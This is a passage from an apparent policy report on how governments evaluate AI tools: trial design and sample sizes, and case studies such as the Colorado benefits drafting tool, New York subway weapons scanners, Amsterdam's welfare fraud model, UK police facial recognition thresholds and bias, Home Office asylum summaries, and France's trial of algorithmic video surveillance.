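Evaluators may prefer to randomise whole teams, so that either everyone in a team has the tool or no one does. People in the same team tend to resemble one another, so each extra member adds less information than someone from another team would. If teams have 20 members and the intra-team correlation is 0.05, meaning that 5% of the variation lies between teams, evaluators must multiply the sample by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95. That gives about 306 people, or 16 teams, per group.

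| Saving to detect | People per group, randomised individually | People per group, randomised in teams of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 minutes a day | 157 | 306 |
| 10 minutes a day | 565 | 1,102 |
| 5 minutes a day | 2,258 | 4,403 |

The Department for Work and Pensions could have run a randomised trial by allocating 157 of its 3,549 licences by lottery among 314 applicants and giving out the other 3,392 as it did. If it had allocated all 3,549 by lottery and followed an equal number of people without the tool, it could have detected a saving of 4 minutes. These figures include only people who supply results, so at the department's response rate of 48% it would have needed to enrol about twice as many. Larger trials are still useful for comparing professions or grades, because each subgroup needs its own sample. But the cross-government trial had 20,000 licences, so a shortage of participants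 cannot explain why it had no randomised comparison.

### A tool that everyone liked and that saved four seconds

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of an AI system, run with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment. The department's adjudicators decide whether people who have lost or left a job qualify for unemployment benefits. When a worker and an employer give conflicting accounts, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The system suggested topics and drafted the questions, and the adjudicator could edit them.

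Eight adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 old claims, about ten a week. They alternated weeks with and without the system, and a random draw decided which condition each of them started with. This crossover design compares each person with themselves, which helps when there are few participants and they differ a lot. Software recorded the time spent on each of 788 drafts. Six senior staff then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

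All eight adjudicators rated the system as useful, six said they would use it regularly, and half believed it saved time. The recorded saving was 4 seconds per draft, which was not statistically significant, and the reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. For complicated claims, the time adjudicators spent editing the drafts cancelled out the time they saved writing them. Overall, the system made no measurable difference, and a satisfaction survey would not have shown this.

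A before-and-after comparison would have overstated the system's benefit. Reviewers preferred the system's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. An agency with only those figures might well have bought the system. But much of the apparent gain did not depend on the system, because reviewers also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Those adjudicators may have been better than average, or they may have taken more care because they were in a study and had no backlog.

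Eight people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Two adjudicators wrote better drafts with the system. Their drafts had been weaker than their colleagues' without it, so the system may help less experienced staff, but this would need to be tested on new recruits. The researchers also had to use a small model that could run inside the agency's secure systems, and a stronger model's output might need less editing. No real claim depended on the output, so the study was closer to a proof of concept than to a pilot, although its evaluation was more rigorous than that of most pilots.

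### Trials that found a benefit

The Swiss State Secretariat for Migration, which places refugees in cantons, tested an algorithm on real cases. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2,000 cases, each a family or a single person. For half of them, the algorithm recommended cantons to achieve the best predicted fit with the labour market across all the cases. For the other half, the recommended canton was random, which approximated the existing procedure. Placement officers made the final decision, and neither they nor the refugees knew whether a recommendation came from the algorithm or was random.

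Over three years, adults in the random group had a job in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or a little under one extra month of work per adult. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so it only just excludes zero. The gap had grown by the end of the third year, when 47.7% of cases in the random group had at least one adult in work and the figure for the algorithm group was 5.2 points higher.

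Each group had an identical set of places in every canton, so the gain came from better matching, not from sending the algorithm's refugees to the strongest labour markets. The researchers took employment data from government registers and lost track of fewer than 3% of adults. However, several of them had invented the method they were evaluating. They registered the main outcome in advance, which limited their room to choose a favourable one, but an independent replication would still be valuable. A survey of placement officers could not have found this effect, because it took years to appear and the officers did not know which recommendations were the algorithm's.

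Public health researchers have run much larger trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in the Lancet in January 2026, reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI sorted the scans for reading by one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear.

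The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that screening with AI was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI passed the test narrowly. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". That goes further than the main result, since the difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without could easily be chance. The secondary results were clearer. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

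The Swedish trial also shows how much larger the samples in the sample-size table need to be when the outcome is rare. A few hundred people are enough to measure minutes saved on paperwork, but even 100,000 participants left wide uncertainty about a serious error that affects fewer than two people in 1,000.

There is less evidence from courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, identifies only one field randomised trial of how AI risk assessments affect judicial decisions.

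*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial with hundreds of child-protection social workers and attributes gains in both efficiency and equity to people overseeing an algorithm. The evidence for routine court work so far comes mainly from laboratory studies. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt cases like those the Los Angeles court decides when the defendant does not respond. On the checks where AI helped most, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The average gains were smaller, and the students had time to spare, so court clerks may not see the same results.

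A trial and a pilot can also complement each other. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot for caseworkers who help people claim public benefits. In a randomised trial, the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, but in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use it less over time. The pilot showed that the accuracy gains found in the trial would not be enough to keep caseworkers using the chatbot.

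### The Australian regulator's blind test

Blind marking can make even a very small test informative. In January and February 2024, Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, paid Amazon Web Services to test whether a language model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Its staff wrote summaries from the same instructions as the model. Five other employees marked both sets without being told that AI had written any of them, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024).

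The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 (81%) and the AI summaries 35 (47%), according to the test report quoted in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI* (Johnson, 2024). The AI scored lower on every criterion. Markers complained that it missed the central point of submissions and got facts wrong, and they generally agreed that using it could create more work. FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reported that the regulator shelved the system straight after the test.

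The scores are out of date because the test used Meta's Llama 2, which is several generations old. The team had also spent only one week tuning the model. Three of the five markers said afterwards that they had suspected AI was involved, so the blinding was imperfect. The test also compared AI with people, whereas most offices would have a person edit the AI's draft. In Colorado, reviewers clearly preferred drafts that adjudicators had edited to the system's unedited drafts, so a poor score for AI on its own is not enough to tell whether it would help staff.

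The public learned of the results because senators asked for them. The regulator's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that the summaries were bland but not misleading. Senators David Shoebridge and David Pocock pressed for the report, and the regulator handed it over in July. It became public about half a year after the test and, as Information Age pointed out, showed that some summaries had contained misleading information. Shoebridge welcomed the test but argued that agencies should publish such results routinely, without a senator having to ask.

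### Cost, delay, spillover and changing models

Rigorous trials take up staff time. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their trial placed a real burden on an agency with a backlog of claims, which limited how many adjudicators could take part. But most of that burden came from measuring quality carefully, which any serious evaluation has to do, and random assignment itself takes little effort. The Department for Work and Pensions had already paid for two large surveys, 19 long interviews and a regression analysis, all of which would have been more informative with random assignment. For a minor tool with little at stake, even an easy trial may not be worth running.

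Delay is a stronger objection for some outcomes than for others. The Swiss agency placed its first refugees in the trial in January 2020, and the results appeared in September 2026, but measuring employment after three years takes at least three years with or without a lottery. The Swedish researchers published in stages, reporting cancer detection and workload well before interval cancers. For office tools, randomising need not add any time. The Department for Work and Pensions took ten months after its trial ended to publish a study that was not randomised, while the Colorado adjudicators had committed to only five weeks.

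An agency that intends to give everyone the tool can still randomise the order in which offices get it. In a stepped-wedge trial, one of the designs listed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), offices switch to the tool on randomly chosen dates until all of them have it.

Spillover occurs when the tool affects people who are supposed to be working without it. A colleague with no licence may receive Copilot's meeting notes, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Or she may have to read the longer papers it helps others produce, which would make it look more useful. Randomising whole teams prevents most of this but requires a larger sample. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) discusses a design that also varies the share of people or cases that get the tool, so that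 evaluators can measure the spillover itself. Few studies of AI-assisted decisions have tried it. A similar problem arises in crossover trials, where an adjudicator may pick up good questions from the system one week and reuse them unaided the next.

The hardest objection to answer is that models change. The Swiss agency kept its algorithm fixed for the whole trial, which made the result easy to interpret but meant testing an early version while better methods appeared. Suppliers of commercial assistants rarely let customers keep a model fixed. If an update arrives halfway through, a randomised trial still gives a fair estimate of the effect of access to the product over the whole period, because the comparison group is measured over the same period, but it can't show which version produced the effect. The UK government advises evaluators to name the model they tested and to repeat the evaluation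 as the system evolves. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study based on interviews with 16 practitioners, lists standard sets of tasks and evaluation tools with version control among the emerging solutions.

An agency could permanently keep a small comparison group of staff who work without the AI assistant, choosing new members by lottery every few months so that nobody waits long for access. It could then compare each new version of the assistant with current work done without it. This would suit an assistant whose supplier updates it every few weeks, but it would work only while some staff can still do the job without AI.

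Conditions can also change during a trial. The pandemic began weeks after the Swiss trial did, and the algorithm had been trained on data from the pre-pandemic labour market. Bansak and colleagues found no clear effect for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but a gain of 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. They had not planned to compare these periods, so the difference should be treated with some caution. Without a comparison group that went through the same disruption, they could not have separated the algorithm's effect from the pandemic's.

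## Error rates in trials that affect the public

A trial that acts on members of the public needs to measure how often the system is wrong, and about whom. A caseworker can discard a poor draft from an AI assistant, but a subway passenger wrongly flagged by a scanner has to stop for a police search, and a welfare applicant wrongly flagged by an algorithm may get a home visit from an investigator.

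Most of these systems pick out people for a closer look. Each person then falls into one of four groups:

| | The system raises an alert | The system raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| There is something to find | Correct alert | Missed case |
| There is nothing to find | False alarm | Correctly left alone |

The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of people with nothing to find. The miss rate is the number of missed cases divided by the number of people with something to find. The share of alerts that are correct is calculated from the total number of alerts, and it can be very low even when the false-alarm rate is also very low.

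### New York's subway scanners

In July 2024, New York City began a 30-day pilot of Evolv's AI weapons scanners at subway stations. CBS News reported that Mayor Eric Adams hoped every turnstile would one day be able to detect a gun. In 2,749 scans at 20 stations, police found 12 knives and no guns, and the scanners gave 118 false alarms.

The police department put the false positive rate at 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. A student article published by Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, put it at 90%. Both figures come from the same 118 false alarms:

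- as a share of all scans: 118 ÷ 2,749 = 4.3%
- as a share of all alerts: 118 ÷ (118 + 12) = 91%

The first figure is useful to a passenger without a weapon because it gives the chance of being stopped for nothing, about 1 in 23. An officer who hears the alarm needs the second, which implies that only about 1 alert in 11 is correct, assuming that each knife set off one alert.

The figures are so far apart because few passengers carry weapons. If p is the share of people who carry one (the base rate), s the share of weapons that the scanner detects and f the false-alarm rate, then:

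share of alerts that are correct = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

In New York, p was at least 12 ÷ 2,749, or 0.44%. If the scanner missed nothing, the formula gives 0.0044 ÷ (0.0044 + 0.9956 × 0.043), which means that about 9% of its alarms were correct. At a building where one visitor in ten carried a knife, 72% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Guns are presumably rarer than knives. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, the scanner would give about 430 false alarms for each gun it found, even if it never missed one.

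The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, called the pilot "objectively a failure" in *Subway Scanners Found Zero Guns*. The false alarms are better evidence for that view than the failure to find guns. If there were one gun per 10,000 passengers, police would expect 0.27 guns in 2,749 scans, so finding none is almost no evidence of whether the scanners can detect them. The police published no count of missed weapons. To get one, they would have had to search passengers who set off no alarm or send testers through with disabled guns. Using testers would have been cheaper and could have been done before the pilot.

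Adams had called the programme "very impressive" and promised for months to release the results. The police eventually issued four sentences, which left out how long each screening took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused. Refusals matter because people carrying guns have the most reason to refuse. The police also gave no details about the 12 knives, according to ArcaMax, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the "correct" alerts found anything dangerous.

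Error rates for live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, also depend on the denominator. Of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25, 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That is an error in 0.5% of alerts, but POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which implies a denominator of about 3.3 million faces. Both rates are low, but an overseer given only the smaller one could not have known what share of alerts were wrong. In Western Australia, police reported nine incorrect alerts among 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial that led to 122 arrests. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) mentions that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. None of these figures covers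 wanted people who walked past the cameras unrecognised.

### Amsterdam's choice of a fairness measure

A single overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Amsterdam took more care over this than most governments when it built Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which to investigate. Staff had previously chosen them by hand. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

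The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's code and documents through a public records request and described them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which directly stated gender or ethnic background. An investigator reviewed each applicant who scored above 0.56 and could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

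The first version of the model gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
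| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city adopted the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the measure in the last row as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. That was a reasonable choice, but an official who preferred the last measure could have truthfully reported that the model was wrong more often when it flagged Dutch people.

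The rows conflict because the groups differed in the data. Dividing the second row by the third shows that about 53% of Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation, compared with 40% of the others. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally cannot treat them equally on every measure. The difference may have been real, or it may have come from caseworkers who were quicker to suspect foreigners, since the city trained the model on past investigations. More statistics on the same records would not settle which.

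The city tested the model in two stages. In the first, the "pre-pilot", it ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. The city then adjusted the training data to give more weight to non-Western applicants who had done nothing wrong and less to those who had. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

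From June to August 2023, the model screened every new application in live use. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city shelved the system in November 2023.

Base rates probably explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas the old process had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. According to the table, the model caught 44% of the Dutch cases that deserved investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of the rest. At those rates, 60% of flags would be correct in data like the training set, but only 11% would be correct if 7% of applicants deserved investigation. The pilot did better than that, but Lighthouse Reports suspected that the threshold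 was too low for real applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports gave no margins of error, so chance may have played a part.

The one serious design fault in the live pilot was the lack of a comparison group, since the model completely replaced the manual process. Sending a random half of the applications through the manual process would have provided one.

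Even so, Amsterdam's trial is the best of the four from an overseer's point of view. The city checked for bias before anyone could be harmed by it, checked again under real conditions, and stopped the trial when the results were bad. The second check was essential because the city had already listed equal treatment as an advantage of Smart Check in the pilot's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, based on the earlier bias analysis.

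### British police and the threshold for a match

For more than a decade, British police have been able to search the Police National Database by face, which they call retrospective facial recognition. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, and software from the company Cognitec looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody photographs. The system is a deployment rather than a pilot, so when the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published a laboratory test of its bias in December 2025, the results came years after a decision-maker would have needed them.

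The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Any match in the second group is false. The results depend heavily on the threshold, the similarity score that a face must reach before the software returns it.

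| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false matches, but it found the correct person less often for Black subjects (87%) than for white (91%) or Asian (98%) subjects. At 0.80, it rarely missed anyone, but nearly all the false matches came from searches for Asian and Black people. Journalists reported that Black women got false matches almost 100 times as often as white women. That ratio compares 9.9% with about 0.1%. It is very imprecise because the lower rate is based on very few errors, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

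Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that their national council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

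The forces were right that a missed suspect can also do harm. But they were counting possible matches, which include false matches as well as correct ones. On the laboratory's photographs, even raising the threshold to 0.90 kept 92% of correct matches. If police lost three quarters of their possible matches, either most of those were false or real crime-scene pictures are so poor that even the right person gets a low score. The police could have found out which by following up a sample of the lost leads, but nobody has published such a check.

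The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the published figures strongly suggest that it is 0.80 or lower. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, it reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office wrote that the software was more likely to wrongly return members of some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but for a Black woman whose photograph is in the database, those circumstances seem to be ordinary police use.

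The test differed from police work in ways that make error rates in real use uncertain. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, but Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a review of Scottish policing that found many custody images unusable for facial recognition. The real database is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The laboratory also did not test the officers who review each match.

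The ethnic mix of the people police search for also affects who is wrongly suggested as a suspect. The laboratory calculated who would be the top-ranked false matches if searches followed the ethnic mix of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian and Black people would make up about 56% of these wrongly suggested suspects, though they account for 17.5% of the arrests used in the calculation. Part of that excess arises because the test database held equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, which the real one surely does not.

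The Home Office relies on a trained operator and an investigator to check each match and catch false ones. False matches are hard to spot because the software selects the strangers who look most like the suspect. According to Bot Mutiny, the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. In a few cases, officers had relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

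Large-scale use has continued. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page from a company that sells such software, cites the inspectorate for a figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The number of correct matches is still unknown. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. Its fairness in practice will depend on who picks the setting and whether they resist the kind of complaints that led to the reversal of the last change.

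In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced a statutory framework and a new independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. Meanwhile, the government has been expanding live facial recognition, and it announced 40 new camera vans in January 2026. When POST published its briefing later that year, the results of a pilot of permanent cameras in south London had still not appeared.

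### Asylum summaries and the problem with minutes saved

In its 2024 trial of AI in asylum cases, the Home Office measured time saved and treated errors as secondary. It tested a language model that summarises the interview transcripts caseworkers read, which can run to 50 pages or more, and a second tool that searches the department's guidance on conditions in other countries.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial of AI summaries in two caseworking units, over two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers had the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less per case reviewing transcripts. Users of the search tool saved 37 minutes.

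Technical specialists checked each summary before a caseworker saw it. They judged 9% of the summaries to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. This was a proper precaution, but the trial therefore tested a tool plus a team of checkers. The 23-minute saving covers only the caseworkers' time, so the Home Office has to subtract the checkers' hours if it keeps them. Without the checkers, roughly 900 faulty summaries would reach caseworkers in every 10,000 cases, and the trial provides no evidence about what would happen next.

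Time saved would be a poor main outcome even with the checkers' hours included, because the department benefits from the saving while a mistake could send an applicant back to danger. Caseworkers can also save time by reading less of the transcript, so a large saving could indicate the over-reliance that the Home Office wanted to avoid. The department interviewed 11 users of the summaries to investigate this, and none felt that the tool had influenced their decisions. It could test this better by putting known errors into summaries of old cases and counting how many the caseworkers catch, which would put no real applicant at risk.

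In the Home Office trial, reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and found similar proportions satisfactory. The department concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality", but the trial was too small to support that conclusion. If 10% of decisions are normally faulty, checking all 429 logged cases would have given reviewers an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate had doubled to about 20%. They checked fewer than 429, and the department did not publish how many.

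Other figures are also based on little data. The department reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so this was six people. One likely reason for their doubts is that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left this out to keep the pilot simple, which made it harder for caseworkers to spot the errors that the department was worried about.

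The evaluation found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every group. It gave no breakdown of the faulty summaries. In *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, criticised the lack of figures on nationality and language. If the 334 logged cases were all the summaries that passed the check, the specialists removed about 33. A breakdown of so few could not have proved bias, but it could have shown whether most came from interviews through interpreters in one language, which would have been worth knowing before a larger trial.

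To their credit, ministers have included the error rate when repeating these results to Parliament. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office gave the 9% figure and said it had agreed its methods with evaluation specialists at the Cabinet Office. In April 2026 an MP asked how the department was preventing faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister, Alex Norris (2026), replied in another answer headed *Asylum* that caseworkers could not use the tool to decide a claim. His reply describes a rule for using the tool, but a caseworker can follow that rule and still be misled by a summary.

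### What happened to the people the systems got wrong

An error rate does not measure harm. One false alarm might delay a person for a minute at a turnstile, while another might lead to a night in a cell, so evaluators also have to find out what happened after each error. None of the four agencies published such a follow-up.

New York counted its false alarms but did not report what happened to the 118 passengers. Amsterdam avoided harm in its pre-pilot by not acting on the results. In the live pilot, the city recorded which applicants the model had wrongly flagged, but the published figures do not cover how they experienced the investigations. The Home Office evaluation does not report whether refused applicants later won an appeal. Comparing appeals between the two groups would take a year or more, but it would catch mistakes that internal reviewers share with caseworkers.

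Applicants who did not know about the tool would find it hard to report a problem with it. EIN reported that a legal opinion by three barristers found aspects of the Home Office's use of AI in asylum cases probably unlawful, particularly where applicants were not informed. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion and published it in March 2026, though a court might disagree with its conclusion. In June, the group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) demanded an independent inspection and remedies for affected applicants.

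The police have said more about harm, but their evidence is weak. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey. Nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. POST noted that in January 2026 police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that involved retrospective facial recognition. The inspectorate later found that police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. With such incomplete records, the count of zero mostly reflects how little anyone was checking for harm. Elected police and crime commissioners similarly attributed the absence of known harm to luck, according to Quinn, a reporter for the news site Digit.

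Even complete arrest records would miss some of the harm. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, was never arrested, but he says police detained him for 30 minutes after live cameras in London wrongly identified him.

### Reasons for withholding error rates

Agencies that withhold error rates usually cite security, commercial secrecy or the risk that people will try to evade the system, and sometimes privacy. Each of these reasons justifies withholding some information, but rarely the error rates.

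Security is the strongest argument for withholding results. If New York published which guns its scanners miss, it would help anyone planning an attack. That is a good reason to give miss rates for particular weapons to an auditor in confidence. The argument doesn't apply to false alarms, screening times or refusals, which wouldn't help an attacker.

Fraud teams, including the one behind the UK's benefit-fraud model, worry more that applicants who know which answers raise the risk score will change them. But a table of false alarms by age or nationality does not reveal those answers, and applicants can't change their age. Amsterdam also handed over its code, which is more than most agencies would need to do. A suspect who learned that the police threshold was 0.80 still couldn't find out his own score, and he could cover his face whether or not he knew the threshold.

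Suppliers have a weaker case for keeping error rates secret than for protecting their source code, where they may have a fair claim. Error rates describe how a product treats the public, and a bad result is commercially sensitive mainly because it makes the product look bad. The National Physical Laboratory named Cognitec's product and version and published its error rates in full. British police bodies have since commissioned a similar test of another company's live system and published a summary as *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. An agency can also make publication a term of the contract before a pilot, while the supplier still wants the sale.

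Privacy law stopped Amsterdam from sharing records on individual applicants, so the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers and gave the journalists only the totals. The process was slow, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, and the journalists had to trust the figures. An official auditor with legal access to the records could check them directly.

None of these arguments justifies withholding findings from a regulator. Police chiefs knew about the bias in September 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law and routinely handles confidential material, learned of it about 14 months later, despite regular contact with the Home Office. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police forces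 can be open about such problems. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying risks of inaccuracy and bias, before the ICO's audit began, according to the regulator's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Sometimes a freedom-of-information request can't produce an error rate because nobody measured it. Social Security Scotland's *AI performance evaluation and system impact* (2025) records that when a member of the public asked for the targets used to judge an AI tool that reads application forms, the agency replied that it had set no formal targets or benchmarks. The surest remedy is to make measurement a requirement before the trial starts, as France did by law when it authorised its trial of algorithmic video surveillance.

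## Trials that a law requires to be evaluated

An experimental law permits an activity for a set period, usually in limited places or for limited purposes, and requires an evaluation before legislators decide whether to continue it. France passed one for algorithmic video surveillance, in which software analyses live camera footage and alerts an operator to events such as a person walking on railway tracks. Such a law should help oversight bodies, because legislators set the scope of the evaluation before anyone knows the results.

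### Experimental laws and sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. An experimental law also expires, but it names something to test and requires a report on it. Ranchordas discusses temporary and experimental rules as a way for legislators to test and review regulation systematically. Flückiger (2024), in *Tracing the Evolutionary Path of Experimental Law*, traces experimental law up to the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets companies test products under its supervision.

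Governments also use experimental laws to pass controversial measures, a purpose that has little to do with evidence. A temporary permission is easier to vote for than a permanent one. France and the Netherlands both used experimental laws this way in the 1970s. France, for example, legalised abortion for five years in 1975 and made the change permanent in 1979. Since 2003 the French constitution has expressly allowed experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration.

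An expiry date may not restrain a government much. WFD (2022), a British body that supports parliaments abroad, concluded that sunset clauses often fail to end emergency laws, and that their effect depends heavily on the reviews that come before renewal. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) also noted a shortage of empirical studies on the subject.

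### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

Article 10 of *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023 relative aux jeux Olympiques* (2023) authorised the trial until 31 March 2025, months after the Paris Games. Police and transport operators could use the software only to protect sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. They could use it in and around the venues and on public transport serving them. The law banned facial recognition and any other use of biometric data, and required a person to supervise the system at all times. Opposition deputies challenged the law, but the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, let the trial go ahead.

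Four organisations took part: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. Cannes used software from the company Videtics, and the other three used software from Wintics.

A government decree gave the evaluation to a committee with an independent chair. Thirteen of its members came from outside the trial, including four parliamentarians as well as experts in technology, data protection and civil liberties. Another ten seats went to the users, including the heads of the police, SNCF and RATP. The Interior Ministry official who chaired the trial's steering committee held one of these ten seats, so she helped evaluate a trial she was also running.

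The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) openly acknowledges what the committee's members could not measure. The government did not formally appoint them until June 2024, after it had chosen the suppliers and fixed the technical requirements. They settled their indicators on 25 July, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony. The Paris police failed to tell them in time about some of the Olympic sites, and kept no statistics during the Olympics because officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

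The law allowed the software to look for eight kinds of event. The figures for intrusions, crowding and abandoned objects below come from RATP during the Olympics, and those for wrong-way movement, crowd surges and fires come from the Paris police during the Paralympics.

| Event | Alerts | False alerts | Committee's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a closed area | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | Broadly satisfactory |
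| Movement in the wrong direction | 21 | 0 | Broadly satisfactory |
| Excessive crowding | 346 | 41 (12%) | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | 2 | 0 | Uncertain |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | Uneven |
| Firearm (Cannes only) | no usable count | many | Uneven, improved over time |
| Fire | 7 | 3 (43%) | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | no usable count | many | Very unsatisfactory |

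Even correct alerts were rarely useful. Of RATP's 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, operators passed only 14 to the security command post. Many of the others showed the company's own staff in places where they were allowed to be. At SNCF, the software raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects in the same period. The railway judged 168 of them false, often because the software had mistaken station furniture or a puddle for luggage. Another 81 were correct but concerned cleaning equipment, which left 21 worth checking. The software also sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects.

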